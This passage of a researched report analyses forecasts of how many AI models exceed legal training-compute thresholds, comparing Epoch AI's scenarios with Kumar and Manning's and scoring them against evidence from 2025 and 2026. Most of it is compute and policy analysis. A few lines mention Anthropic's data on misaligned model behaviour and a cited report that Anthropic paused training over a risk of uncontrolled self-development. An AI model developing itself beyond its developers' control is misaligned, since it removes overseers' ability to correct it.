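| 2027 | 5.0 × 10^27 | 39 | 25 | 48 | 15 |
| 2028 | 2.1 × 10^28 | 48 | 34 | 81 | 15 |

The total of 81 matches Kumar and Manning's median. Their full forecast draws its inputs at random and lowers the training share over time, so the match is partly luck. Above 10^25 FLOP, the formula gives about 140 new models in the four years. Their figure of 165 would then include about 25 models from before 2025. This is plausible, because an Epoch AI list from around that time has 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP.

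When the number of new models rises by a constant amount each year, the running total grows roughly with the square of time. In a workshop version of the paper, Kumar and Manning accordingly describe the growth as superlinear but subexponential, meaning faster than a straight line but slower than the exponential growth of compute.

For a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run to date, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. The growth rate of compute has no direct effect on this number, since the largest run is always ten times the threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) recommends identifying 10 to 20 models for scrutiny, and the forecast falls within that range. Because the threshold rises with the largest run, older models eventually fall below it. If the largest run grows 4.1 times a year, this happens to a record-setting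 model after about 20 months.

### How sensitive the division is

If only the growth rate changes in the simplified formula, growth of 3.4 times a year gives 74 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and growth of 6.3 times gives 98. The difference is modest because the count depends on the logarithm of the largest run's size. Cutting only the training share, from 40% to 30%, lowers each year's count by only about two models.

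The largest run's share of total compute has a much stronger effect on the count. The table implies about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP of total training compute for 2028. If the largest run uses half of it, the formula gives 13 new models above 10^26 FLOP that year. If the largest run uses 5%, the formula gives 84, because far more compute is left for other models. The count therefore depends more on whether one company or many can afford very large runs than on how fast total compute grows.

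The exponent hardly changes the number of models near the top, but it matters more as a fixed threshold falls further behind the largest run. At the middle share, lowering the exponent from 1.1 to 0.9 raises the number of models above a tenth of the largest run from 14.3 to 14.7, and the number above a hundredth from about 26 to 33.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023, for which model counts were already known. This test can show whether the method works for smaller models, but it provides little evidence of how well the method forecasts models above the legal thresholds, because GPT-4 passed 10^25 FLOP only in 2023 and no known model had passed 10^26 by then.

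The 40% share for released models looks high, given that final training runs took only about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. Using 7% instead of 40%, with the other inputs unchanged, would remove about 11 models from each year's count. If the forecast also started from too low a total, the two errors would partly cancel out.

### Building down from the largest run

Epoch AI calculates the compute of the largest training run from the cost of acquiring its cluster, the FLOP/s that each dollar buys, and the length of the run. The forecast starts with a cluster cost of about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, close to the estimated $4 billion for the cluster that trained Grok-3.

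At $34,000 per H100, the middle of Epoch AI's price range, $3 billion buys about 88,000 chips. Running for 100 days at half their peak 16-bit speed, they would perform about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, which is between Epoch AI's two estimates for Grok-3. The forecast assumes that price-performance improves by about 30% a year and that run length grows by about 13% a year. It allows for runs staying at 100 days if competition pushes companies to release models often, and for runs lengthening to about nine months.

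The next step is to estimate how far below the largest training run the other models will be. Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured each model's distance above or below it. The analysts rescaled these distances so that the largest run equals 1, which gives a historical distribution of training compute relative to that run. They found that the distribution's shape varies a lot from year to year but has no clear trend over time.

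They then adjust the distribution so that a chosen number of models use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A separate projection gives the total number of notable models for each year. The program draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above each threshold.

### Three investment scenarios

Epoch AI's scenarios differ in their assumptions about investment in the largest cluster, the number of notable models a year, and the number of models near the top.

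| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, above a tenth of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP, start of 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, investment levels off once companies finish the clusters they are already building, and only one or two developers keep spending at the top level. For this scenario, Epoch AI looked at projects such as a reported cluster of 400,000 Nvidia chips, which it estimated would cost about $17 billion. It doesn't consider this combination of low investment and few large models especially likely, but chose it because it produces the lowest model counts.

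The median scenario continues past trends until 2030, when shortages of power and chips slow investment growth to 20% a year. In this scenario, 10 models are above 10^26 at the start of 2026. Models above 10^27 appear about a year after those above 10^26 and number more than 100 by 2030.

In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy and bring in trillions of dollars within a decade. Developers get around permitting delays and build faster than expected. Money is also spread over many more companies and models, so 56 models come within a factor of ten of the largest run. The first models above 10^28 FLOP arrive in 2027, compared with 2028 in the median scenario and 2029 in the conservative one.

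The median scenario's investment figures don't quite match its description. Epoch AI says that investment has roughly tripled each year and that the trend will continue, but $3 billion tripling for five years would reach about $730 billion. Reaching the scenario's 2030 figure of $200 billion takes growth of only 2.3 times a year. Part of the gap comes from a late correction that lowered the 2030 figure from about $300 billion because total power demand looked too high.

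This affects the forecast of the largest run more than the count above 10^26. With $200 billion and the middle values for hardware and run length, the largest run of 2030 would use about 2.5 × 10^29 FLOP, or 2,500 times the American threshold. Even the conservative scenario's $30 billion would pay for a run almost 400 times the threshold. In either case, many smaller models would also cross it.

Epoch AI also gives an 80% interval around each scenario, which covers uncertainty about hardware, run length and the distribution of model sizes, but not about the three inputs that define the scenarios. Epoch AI uses the range from 61 to 528 to show plausible extremes and attaches no probability to it.

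### Testing Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI tested the method by using only data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would exceed each of four high compute thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average. With data only up to 2019, before GPT-3 and the growth of large language models, the average error was 8.5 models.

An error of 5 models is small compared with the 44 notable models with known compute released in 2023, but it is half of the 10 models that the median scenario has above 10^26 at the start of 2026. The test also simplified the forecast by extrapolating training compute directly, so it provides evidence about how the model count follows from the compute trend, but not about the investment scenarios.

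The sensitivity analysis varied each input between its low and high values and measured the change in the number of models above 10^26. In the early years, the number of models near the largest run matters most. By 2030 it matters little, because the largest runs are far above 10^26 and most of the models counted are well below those runs. The total number of notable models becomes more important.

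The shape of the size distribution affects the count throughout. Using the distribution from 2010 instead of 2017 can change the count by up to a factor of two. Investment has a smaller effect, and hardware and run length have very little effect. The analysts still used investment to define the scenarios because a sum of money is easier to interpret than the shape of a distribution.

The total number of models is hard to project because the historical trend is unclear. The number of notable models with known compute grew by 18% a year from 2010, and the median scenario assumes that this growth will continue. But the number has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch AI thinks most of the fall is due to a reporting delay, because a paper can take years to collect enough citations to count as notable. An older copy of the database supports this explanation, since it showed a similar decline starting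 in an earlier year.

For 2010 to 2024, a straight line fits the counts slightly better than exponential growth, and the conservative scenario uses the straight line. When the data are extended back to 2000, exponential growth fits better. By 2030, the forecast is 68 models a year with the straight line and 162 with exponential growth.

Epoch AI also checked whether the world could power all these training runs. In the median scenario, training needs about 1 gigawatt in 2026 and 50 gigawatts in 2030. Forecasts of total AI power demand in 2030 centre on about 100 gigawatts, so half would be left for research and for serving users. In the aggressive scenario, training needs 700 gigawatts and up to $13 trillion of hardware, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

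Some of the scenarios rest partly on judgement. In March 2025, 13 Epoch AI staff members forecast investment and the number of models near the top, and the chosen paths roughly match their average forecasts. In the aggressive scenario, the analysts set the share of models near the top mainly to match an earlier staff forecast, so agreement with staff opinion is not independent support for the results.

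### Why the two forecasts differ

The largest run's share of the year's training compute is similar across the forecasts. In Epoch AI's median scenario, all models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one, so its share is around 20%. The middle of Kumar and Manning's range is 16%.

The two forecasts differ more on models below the largest. Epoch AI forecasts that 11 models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, fewer than the 14 to 16 a year that Kumar and Manning expect through 2028. But Epoch AI's historical distribution also contains many models well below the largest, and as training compute grows, this larger group crosses fixed thresholds too. Epoch AI expects 10^26 FLOP, the largest training scale in 2025, to be average in 2030.

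Kumar and Manning's division has no such cluster, because every tenfold band contains about the same number of models. The simplified formula gives 76 new models above 10^26 in 2028 and 2029 combined, while Epoch AI's median is about 155. The difference is smaller in the near term, when only the largest models are above the threshold.

Both forecasts assume that developers will continue to distribute compute among models much as they have in the past. Epoch AI leaves out the effect of better algorithms on investment, partly because estimates of algorithmic progress range from a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 per year. It also leaves out the effect of the laws. If developers sized their runs to finish just below 10^26, fewer models would exceed it, even if compute and spending grew as forecast.

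### What counts as a model

Epoch AI counts notable models that involve a new training run above the threshold. It doesn't count post-trained versions of an existing model separately. For example, DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by further training its V3 model, so the two count as one. Kumar and Manning count foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks.

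Both forecasts rely on publicly known models. The historical data leave out models that companies train but never reveal, and a released model appears only months after its training began. Some notable models also lack a compute estimate. In 2023, compute was known for 44 of the 70 notable base models. Epoch AI expects it to be known for 140 of 155 by 2030, so it considers the effect on the forecast small.

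Counting only notable models misses more models further below the largest training run. Epoch AI found at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but only 84 of them were both notable and had a compute estimate. Almost every model near the largest run qualifies as notable, so the forecasts for 2026 miss few models. By 2030, however, the largest run would use more than a thousand times as much compute as a 10^26 FLOP model. If the same fourfold ratio applied to all 235 models in the median scenario, the true total would be about 900. That is probably too high, since many of the 235 would have been released when 10^26 FLOP was still close to the largest run.

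Even a complete count of models would differ from the number a law covers. Epoch AI's way of counting fits European law fairly well, because further training by the same provider normally doesn't create a new model under that law. But it would miss heavy modifications by another company, and it doesn't account for providers successfully contesting the presumption of systemic risk or the Commission designating a smaller model.

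The reach of the state laws in California, New York and Illinois depends on the number of developers as well as the number of models. A single company could develop a dozen of the models above 10^26 and still count as one frontier developer. Neither forecast projects how many companies will cross the threshold, and Epoch AI lists this as a question for future work.

The laws also count the compute used in post-training, which the main figures in Epoch AI's database leave out. A forecast based on those figures would therefore miss a model that crosses 10^26 only when post-training is included.

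### Newer evidence from 2026

No comparable forecast appears to have replaced these two in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its ten newest publications in early December, contains no revised model count. The closest to a new prediction is Bertuzzi's (2026) remark in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP in the months after April. This is consistent with the 30 new models the simplified formula gives for 2026, but "tens" is too vague to distinguish between the forecasts.

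Some of the forecast's inputs now have newer estimates. On its November 2026 dashboard, Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing 5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 49% a year, compared with 4.6 times and about 30% in the 2025 forecast. Both updates would raise the projected size of the largest run, but the sensitivity analysis suggests that better hardware alone would add few models to the count above 10^26.

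The dashboard's figure for new chips, by contrast, suggests that Kumar and Manning's growth assumption is too high. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock of computing power will eventually grow at the same rate, well below the 4.1 times a year that they assumed. With growth of 2.5 times a year from 2025, the simplified formula gives 63 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, compared with 81.

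A developer's compute can still grow faster than the world's stock of chips if the developer takes a larger share of that stock. But according to Epoch AI, only about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, a smaller share than in 2024. This supports Kumar and Manning's assumption that the share for training will fall. However, that half covers all research and training, so the share used to train released models could be much less than 40%.

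## Which models have crossed so far, and how well have the forecasts held up?

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. The public record lists only four models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, all from 2025, and only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Grok 4, have estimates clearly above it. Very few figures exist for 2026. Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, while the other leading developers keep their totals secret.

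Epoch AI's projection of 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026 was probably too high, and the $10 billion model that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought possible by 2025 did not appear. Other forecasts may be right, but nobody outside the companies can check them.

### Models above 10^25 FLOP

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Inflection AI, a start-up, followed that November with Inflection-2, the only model on Epoch AI's list whose training compute comes directly from the developer's announcement. The announced figure of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP does not settle the model's legal classification, because the European presumption requires more than 10^25.

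To compile the list, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases from seven developers with enough chips for such runs, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It then searched leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to be above the threshold, and checked the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing open models. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale.

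Epoch AI labels nine of the 33 entries high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative. Eight of the speculative entries have no compute figure. Three of those eight are video generators: OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3. Meta's Movie Gen had used slightly less than 10^25 FLOP, so Epoch's analysts reasoned that a better video model from a company with more chips had probably used more.

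Inflection-2.5 is on the list because the analysts assumed that it used at least as much compute as Inflection-2, which it outperformed on a range of tests. They entered 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, although its developer reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

Nine of the 33 models have estimates between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 and would drop below the threshold if the true figures were half the estimates. Epoch AI also found 22 models that it believes are under 10^25 but can't confidently rule out. The true total in mid-2025 could therefore have been in the twenties, or as high as 55.

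The 33 models come from 12 developers, among them the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19.

There appears to be no newer public count. Epoch AI published ten data insights between mid-September and mid-November 2026, but none of them gives the number of models above a threshold. The European Commission may have a fuller record, since providers have to notify it of models above 10^25 FLOP and include a compute estimate.

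### The known runs above 10^26 FLOP

The table lists GPT-4, Inflection-2, the four models with estimates above 10^26, and what is public about later models.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated, from second-hand reports |
| Inflection-2 (Inflection AI) | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Disclosed |
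| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 to 4.6 × 10^26 | Estimated, from hardware and training time |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 or 2.1 × 10^26 | Estimated; Epoch AI's two figures conflict |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Estimated, speculative |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Estimated |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Total unknown |
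| Most Claude models of 2026 (Anthropic) | 2026 | Less than 10^26 | Disclosed as an upper limit |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | | Unknown |

The higher figure for GPT-4.5 fits its cost better. Epoch AI expects the model to have cost slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. At the price per operation that Epoch AI's Grok 4 estimates imply, even $200 million would have bought 2 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-4.5 therefore probably exceeded the American threshold, although OpenAI has never confirmed it.

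The estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much weaker. Epoch AI started from its estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used 1 × 10^25 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and reasoned that Opus 4 was a larger model from a later generation. This gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is 10^26, so the evidence hardly favours either side of the threshold.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

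Until 2025, each whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch inferred this from OpenAI's hardware, schedule and methods, because the company hasn't published the training compute for either model.

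One obstacle was a shortage of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000. At 40% utilisation, 200,000 H100s would need almost five months for such a run. Using 100 times GPT-4's training compute in the same amount of time would take about 800,000 H100s, more chips than OpenAI had. The company also needed its chips to serve users and run experiments, so he thought tying up half of them for three months "would be pretty irresponsible".

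The same calculation applies to later generations. To train a model 100 times larger every two years, a developer would have to expand its capacity tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. With three years between generations, capacity would have to grow about fivefold a year.

OpenAI had also found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, tripling post-training compute could then improve a model at least as much as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pre-training adds $400 million to the bill, while tripling post-training adds $4 million.

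Epoch AI estimates that the new methods reduced the pre-training needed for a given performance by about a factor of ten. In its illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of improved post-training match a model that previously cost $202 million. The estimate is rough, relies on limited data, and varies with the test used to measure performance.

OpenAI could have applied the same post-training to GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires generating very many answers, and a larger model generates them more slowly, so each experiment would have taken longer and been more expensive. The training tasks and data also take time to design and collect. OpenAI was under pressure to release a model soon because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and many people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. A smaller model is also cheaper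 to run for users, but Epoch AI doubts how much this mattered, since OpenAI could have distilled a large model into a small one.

Figures from late 2026 support the idea that post-training produced most of the gains. They concern pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses internally, as reported by a Chinese technology site in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*:

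| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was clearly the best at predicting text, but o1 and o3 scored higher on the index. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 despite almost identical losses. These results support Epoch AI's explanation, but they don't establish how much compute GPT-5 used, because the index is Anthropic's own and the comparison doesn't include GPT-5.

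Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months, and tripling it from there would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that "GPT-6" would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good pre-training data or reinforcement-learning tasks limited its training.

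### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, some considerably less. They include models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Kaplan repeated the figure the same day.

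As reported, the statement includes no model names or totals. "Most" is consistent with anything from one model above 10^26 to nearly half of the company's models. If Anthropic released ten models during the year, up to four could have crossed.

The largest models are the most likely exceptions. Kaplan's data on misaligned behaviour list four recent models in order of pre-trained model size: Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* describes Mythos, which Anthropic revealed in April 2026, as part of a new class of larger models.

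One commenter in the online discussion *reevaluating ai 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and china* guessed that the big model of 2026 had 1.3 trillion active parameters and might be roughly Mythos 5. By the 6 × P × D formula, a model of that size passes 10^26 FLOP after about 13 trillion training tokens, and Meta had already trained Llama 3.1-405B on more than 15 trillion. Mythos 5 probably crossed the threshold if the guess is right, but the parameter count rests only on the commenter's judgement.

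It is also unclear what McCandlish counted. If he left out reinforcement learning, some of these models could still be above 10^26 under the state laws. If several releases share one base model, the figure for each also depends on whether it includes the base model's training. For example, with a base of 9.8 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24 of further training per release, the full total for each model is 1.03 × 10^26, but counting only the new training gives 5 × 10^24.

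McCandlish also argued that a legal threshold of 10^26 could miss some capable models. That argument makes sense only if his figures roughly follow the legal definition, which includes the base model and post-training. Uncertainty remains about models close to the threshold and about compute for synthetic data, which European and American rules may treat differently.

No outsider has verified the figure, and it helps Anthropic's case in a policy debate. Since June 2026 the company has recommended lowering the training threshold for large developers to 10^25, and the disclosure suggests the current threshold misses important models. But McCandlish said the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that publishing the information hurt the company competitively.

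Anthropic also had legal reasons to be careful, because it had just listed on the stock exchange. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observed that American securities law lets investors challenge every choice behind a published technical figure. He was discussing pre-training loss, but the same risk might explain why Anthropic gave a loose upper limit for compute instead of a total for each model.

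The claim is plausible if Anthropic's training methods have improved as much as it tells investors. In a video for the share offering, co-founder Tom Brown said that a "compute multiplier" of 4 means training the same model with a quarter of the compute, and that multipliers accumulate. Two such improvements would cut the compute needed by a factor of 16, so a model that once needed 10^27 FLOP would need about 6 × 10^25.

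The size of the multipliers remains secret. Anthropic's chart shows them rising from July 2024 to October 2026, but its logarithmic axis has no numbers and a footnote describes the points as illustrative, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026). Omar Khattab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said the footnote made the chart empty of content. A former Claude Code developer replied that such footnotes are standard legal language. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, claims that the company could already retrain Mythos with a fraction of the original compute.

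The disclosure reveals little about other companies' training compute, which McCandlish acknowledged Anthropic doesn't know. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than they do. If so, a competitor probably used more compute to train an equally capable model, and more of its models may be above 10^26 FLOP. The disclosure also gives reason to doubt the high estimate for Claude Opus 4, since many of Anthropic's later models apparently needed less than 10^26 FLOP.

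### OpenAI's 2026 models

Twelve days before McCandlish's statement, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, which gives the pre-training loss of the company's models on its internal code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. It had fallen below 0.8 by late 2026, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

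thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then steep improvement from GPT-5.3. This fits the view that OpenAI concentrated on post-training for most of 2024 and 2025 and later returned to scaling up pre-training. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, likewise described its model "Spud" as a new pre-training run, and Big Technology called it a massive new base model.

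Outsiders can't work out from loss how many operations a run took, because better algorithms and data also reduce loss. OpenAI attributes most of the steep improvement in 2026 to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, but it doesn't separate the effect of research from that of compute. Some of the apparent change may also come from the measurement. The researcher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI may have switched between two ways of dividing text into tokens during the period, which would affect the scores.

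Microsoft then measured its MAI-2 base model on the same code and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two models are therefore comparable in quality, but Microsoft did not report the total training compute either.

Some of the largest runs were delayed. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI had its largest planned frontier training run on hold while it strengthened its safety controls, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next flagship from November 2026 to January 2027, according to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026). Anthropic's run therefore can't add to the number of models that have crossed a threshold by the start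 of 2027, and OpenAI's may not either.

### Scoring the forecasts

| Forecast | Due | Public evidence in December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: models costing over $1 billion | 2024 | All of OpenAI's final runs from about that year cost $480 million | Failed, counting final runs |
| Rahman and colleagues: top models pass 10^26 FLOP | 2024 | Grok-3, released in February 2025 | Two months late |
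| Amodei: possibly a $10 billion model | 2025 | Grok 4, at about $490 million | Failed |
| Epoch AI: 10 models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2026 | Four candidates, two of them clear | Probably too high |
| Epoch AI: first models above 10^27 FLOP | About early 2026 | None identified | Unconfirmed |
| Epoch AI: "GPT-6" uses more compute than GPT-4.5 | Next flagship | Much lower pre-training loss, no total | Likely but unproven |
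| Epoch AI: about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP | Start of 2027 | No count | Cannot be judged |
| Cottier and colleagues: a $1 billion run | Start of 2027 | Nothing known above Grok 4's cost | Unconfirmed |

Amodei made his two forecasts in August 2023, according to Meyer (2024), *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*. Meyer doesn't specify which costs he meant. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. From $100 million in March 2023, costs would have had to grow 3.6-fold a year to reach $1 billion by the end of 2024, and more than fivefold a year to reach $10 billion by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, told Meyer that costs were roughly tripling each year, so Amodei's forecasts required growth to speed up.

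If cost means the purchase price of the training cluster, the $1 billion forecast holds up but the $10 billion one does not. Grok-3, which existed by early 2025 and probably began training in 2024, was trained on a cluster that cost an estimated $4 billion to buy. Amodei had said only that a $10 billion model "may" exist by 2025, and that sum would have exceeded OpenAI's entire projected spending on R&D compute that year, which was about $9 billion.

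Epoch AI's forecast for the start of 2026 is harder to dismiss. Its median scenario had 10 models above 10^26. The public record has four candidates, or three if xAI built Grok 4 on Grok-3's base model, because Epoch AI counts each new training run only once. GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models without a compute figure may also have crossed, but at least six of them would need to have crossed for the total to reach 10. When Epoch AI tested its method on past data, it was off by five models on average, so if the true total were five, the forecast would have missed by a typical amount.

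Reaching 30 models by the start of 2027 would require about 20 more to cross the threshold in 2026 if about 10 had crossed by the start of that year, as forecast, and about 26 more if only four had. Anthropic, one of the richest developers, has said that most of its models stayed below the threshold, which makes 30 less likely. The total could be closer to 10, as in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, although even that is more than twice the number of models known to have crossed.

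The forecasts are also harder to check when a developer releases a model but withholds the information needed to estimate its training compute, because the model may have crossed 10^26 without appearing in the data.

The growth trend held through Grok-3, whose estimated compute was close to what fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 implied. Another 22 months of that growth would multiply Grok-3's compute by about 19. The largest run would then reach roughly 8 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026, with a range of 6.7 × 10^27 to 8.8 × 10^27 depending on which of Epoch AI's two estimates of Grok-3's compute is used.

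That is about 80 times the limit that most of the year's Claude models stayed under. The comparison exaggerates the conflict, because the trend describes the largest run by any company, while McCandlish described most of one company's models. A fairer comparison is with Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known run. The trend value is 16 times Grok 4's estimated compute. Seventeen months had passed since Grok 4 without a publicly known larger run, longer than any gap between records since GPT-3.

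Training compute had been growing much more slowly for the best-performing models than for the largest ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute. Extending that rate to December 2026 gives at most about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the limit in Anthropic's disclosure. This slower trend would have given a much better forecast of a leading Claude model's compute in 2026 than the trend for the largest models.

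A secret run of 8 × 10^27 FLOP is hard to rule out completely, so we can't conclusively judge either the fivefold trend or the run sizes in *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario with its own compute forecast. But such a run would have been very difficult. At 40% utilisation, it would have occupied all of Colossus 2, the largest data centre operating in September 2026, for about nine months. At $2 per H100-hour, it would have cost about $11 billion, more than a fifth of OpenAI's planned total compute spending that year.

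## How uncertain are extrapolations of compute and spending?

The largest training run would reach 10^28 FLOP in May 2027 if training compute grew fivefold each year from Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, or in October 2029 if it only doubled each year. Epoch AI's margin of error for the growth rate accounts for about six months of uncertainty in the date. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the possibility that growth changes, because power, chips or money run short or because developers choose to wait, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in 2026.

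### Errors in the data, the fit and the trend

Errors in the starting estimate and the fitted growth rate carry over into an extrapolation. Even if the past growth rate is measured perfectly, the extrapolation will be wrong if growth later speeds up or slows down.

The table applies the crossing-date formula, ln(T/C)/ln(g), from 1 July 2025. The starting compute is either the central estimate for Grok 4, a third of that estimate, or three times that estimate.

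| Line | Compute in mid-2025 | Growth of 2 a year | Growth of 3 a year | Growth of 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | February 2028 | February 2027 | August 2026 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | July 2026 | February 2026 | December 2025 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 | Already passed | Already passed | Already passed |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.7 × 10^26 | May 2031 | March 2029 | January 2028 |
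| 10^28 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 | October 2029 | March 2028 | May 2027 |
| 10^28 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^27 | March 2028 | March 2027 | September 2026 |

If the starting estimate is wrong by a factor of three, the dates for reaching 10^27 and 10^28 shift equally, by 8 months at fivefold annual growth, 12 months at threefold and 19 months at twofold. A change in the growth rate affects the date for 10^28 more, because 10^28 is more than four doublings above the central starting estimate and 10^27 is only one. Each doubling takes about 5 months at fivefold growth and 12 months at twofold, so slowing from fivefold to twofold growth delays 10^27 by 7 months and 10^28 by almost two and a half years.

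If training compute triples each year, an error of up to a factor of three either way in the estimate for the latest run gives a two-year range of dates for reaching a threshold. Varying annual growth from twofold to fivefold gives an equally wide range only when the threshold is about 11 times the starting compute, or just under 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A better estimate of the latest run therefore improves forecasts more for thresholds below that level, while a better estimate of future growth helps more for those above it.

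All three dates projected for reaching 10^27 FLOP from the central starting estimate had passed by December 2026, with no publicly known run of that size. A developer may have kept such a run secret, growth may have been slower than projected, or the starting estimate may be too high. If the largest run of mid-2025 used 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, threefold annual growth would not reach 10^27 until February 2027. But then Epoch AI's two estimates for Grok-3, both above 1.7 × 10^26, would also have to be too high.

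The error in the fitted growth rate looks small by comparison. Epoch AI estimates growth of five times a year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. From the central starting point, that range puts the first run of 10^28 FLOP between March and August 2027.

Estimates of growth also depend on the period they cover. According to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a January summary of Epoch AI's data, the world's total AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By late October, Epoch AI estimated that new capacity was growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024, below the bottom of that interval. The figures differ partly in whether they measure total or new capacity, but the starting year also matters. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived, and only the estimate that starts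 in 2022 includes that surge.

### The 2030 study and what has changed

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, when the largest run would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It estimated how large a run each physical limit would allow by then:

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
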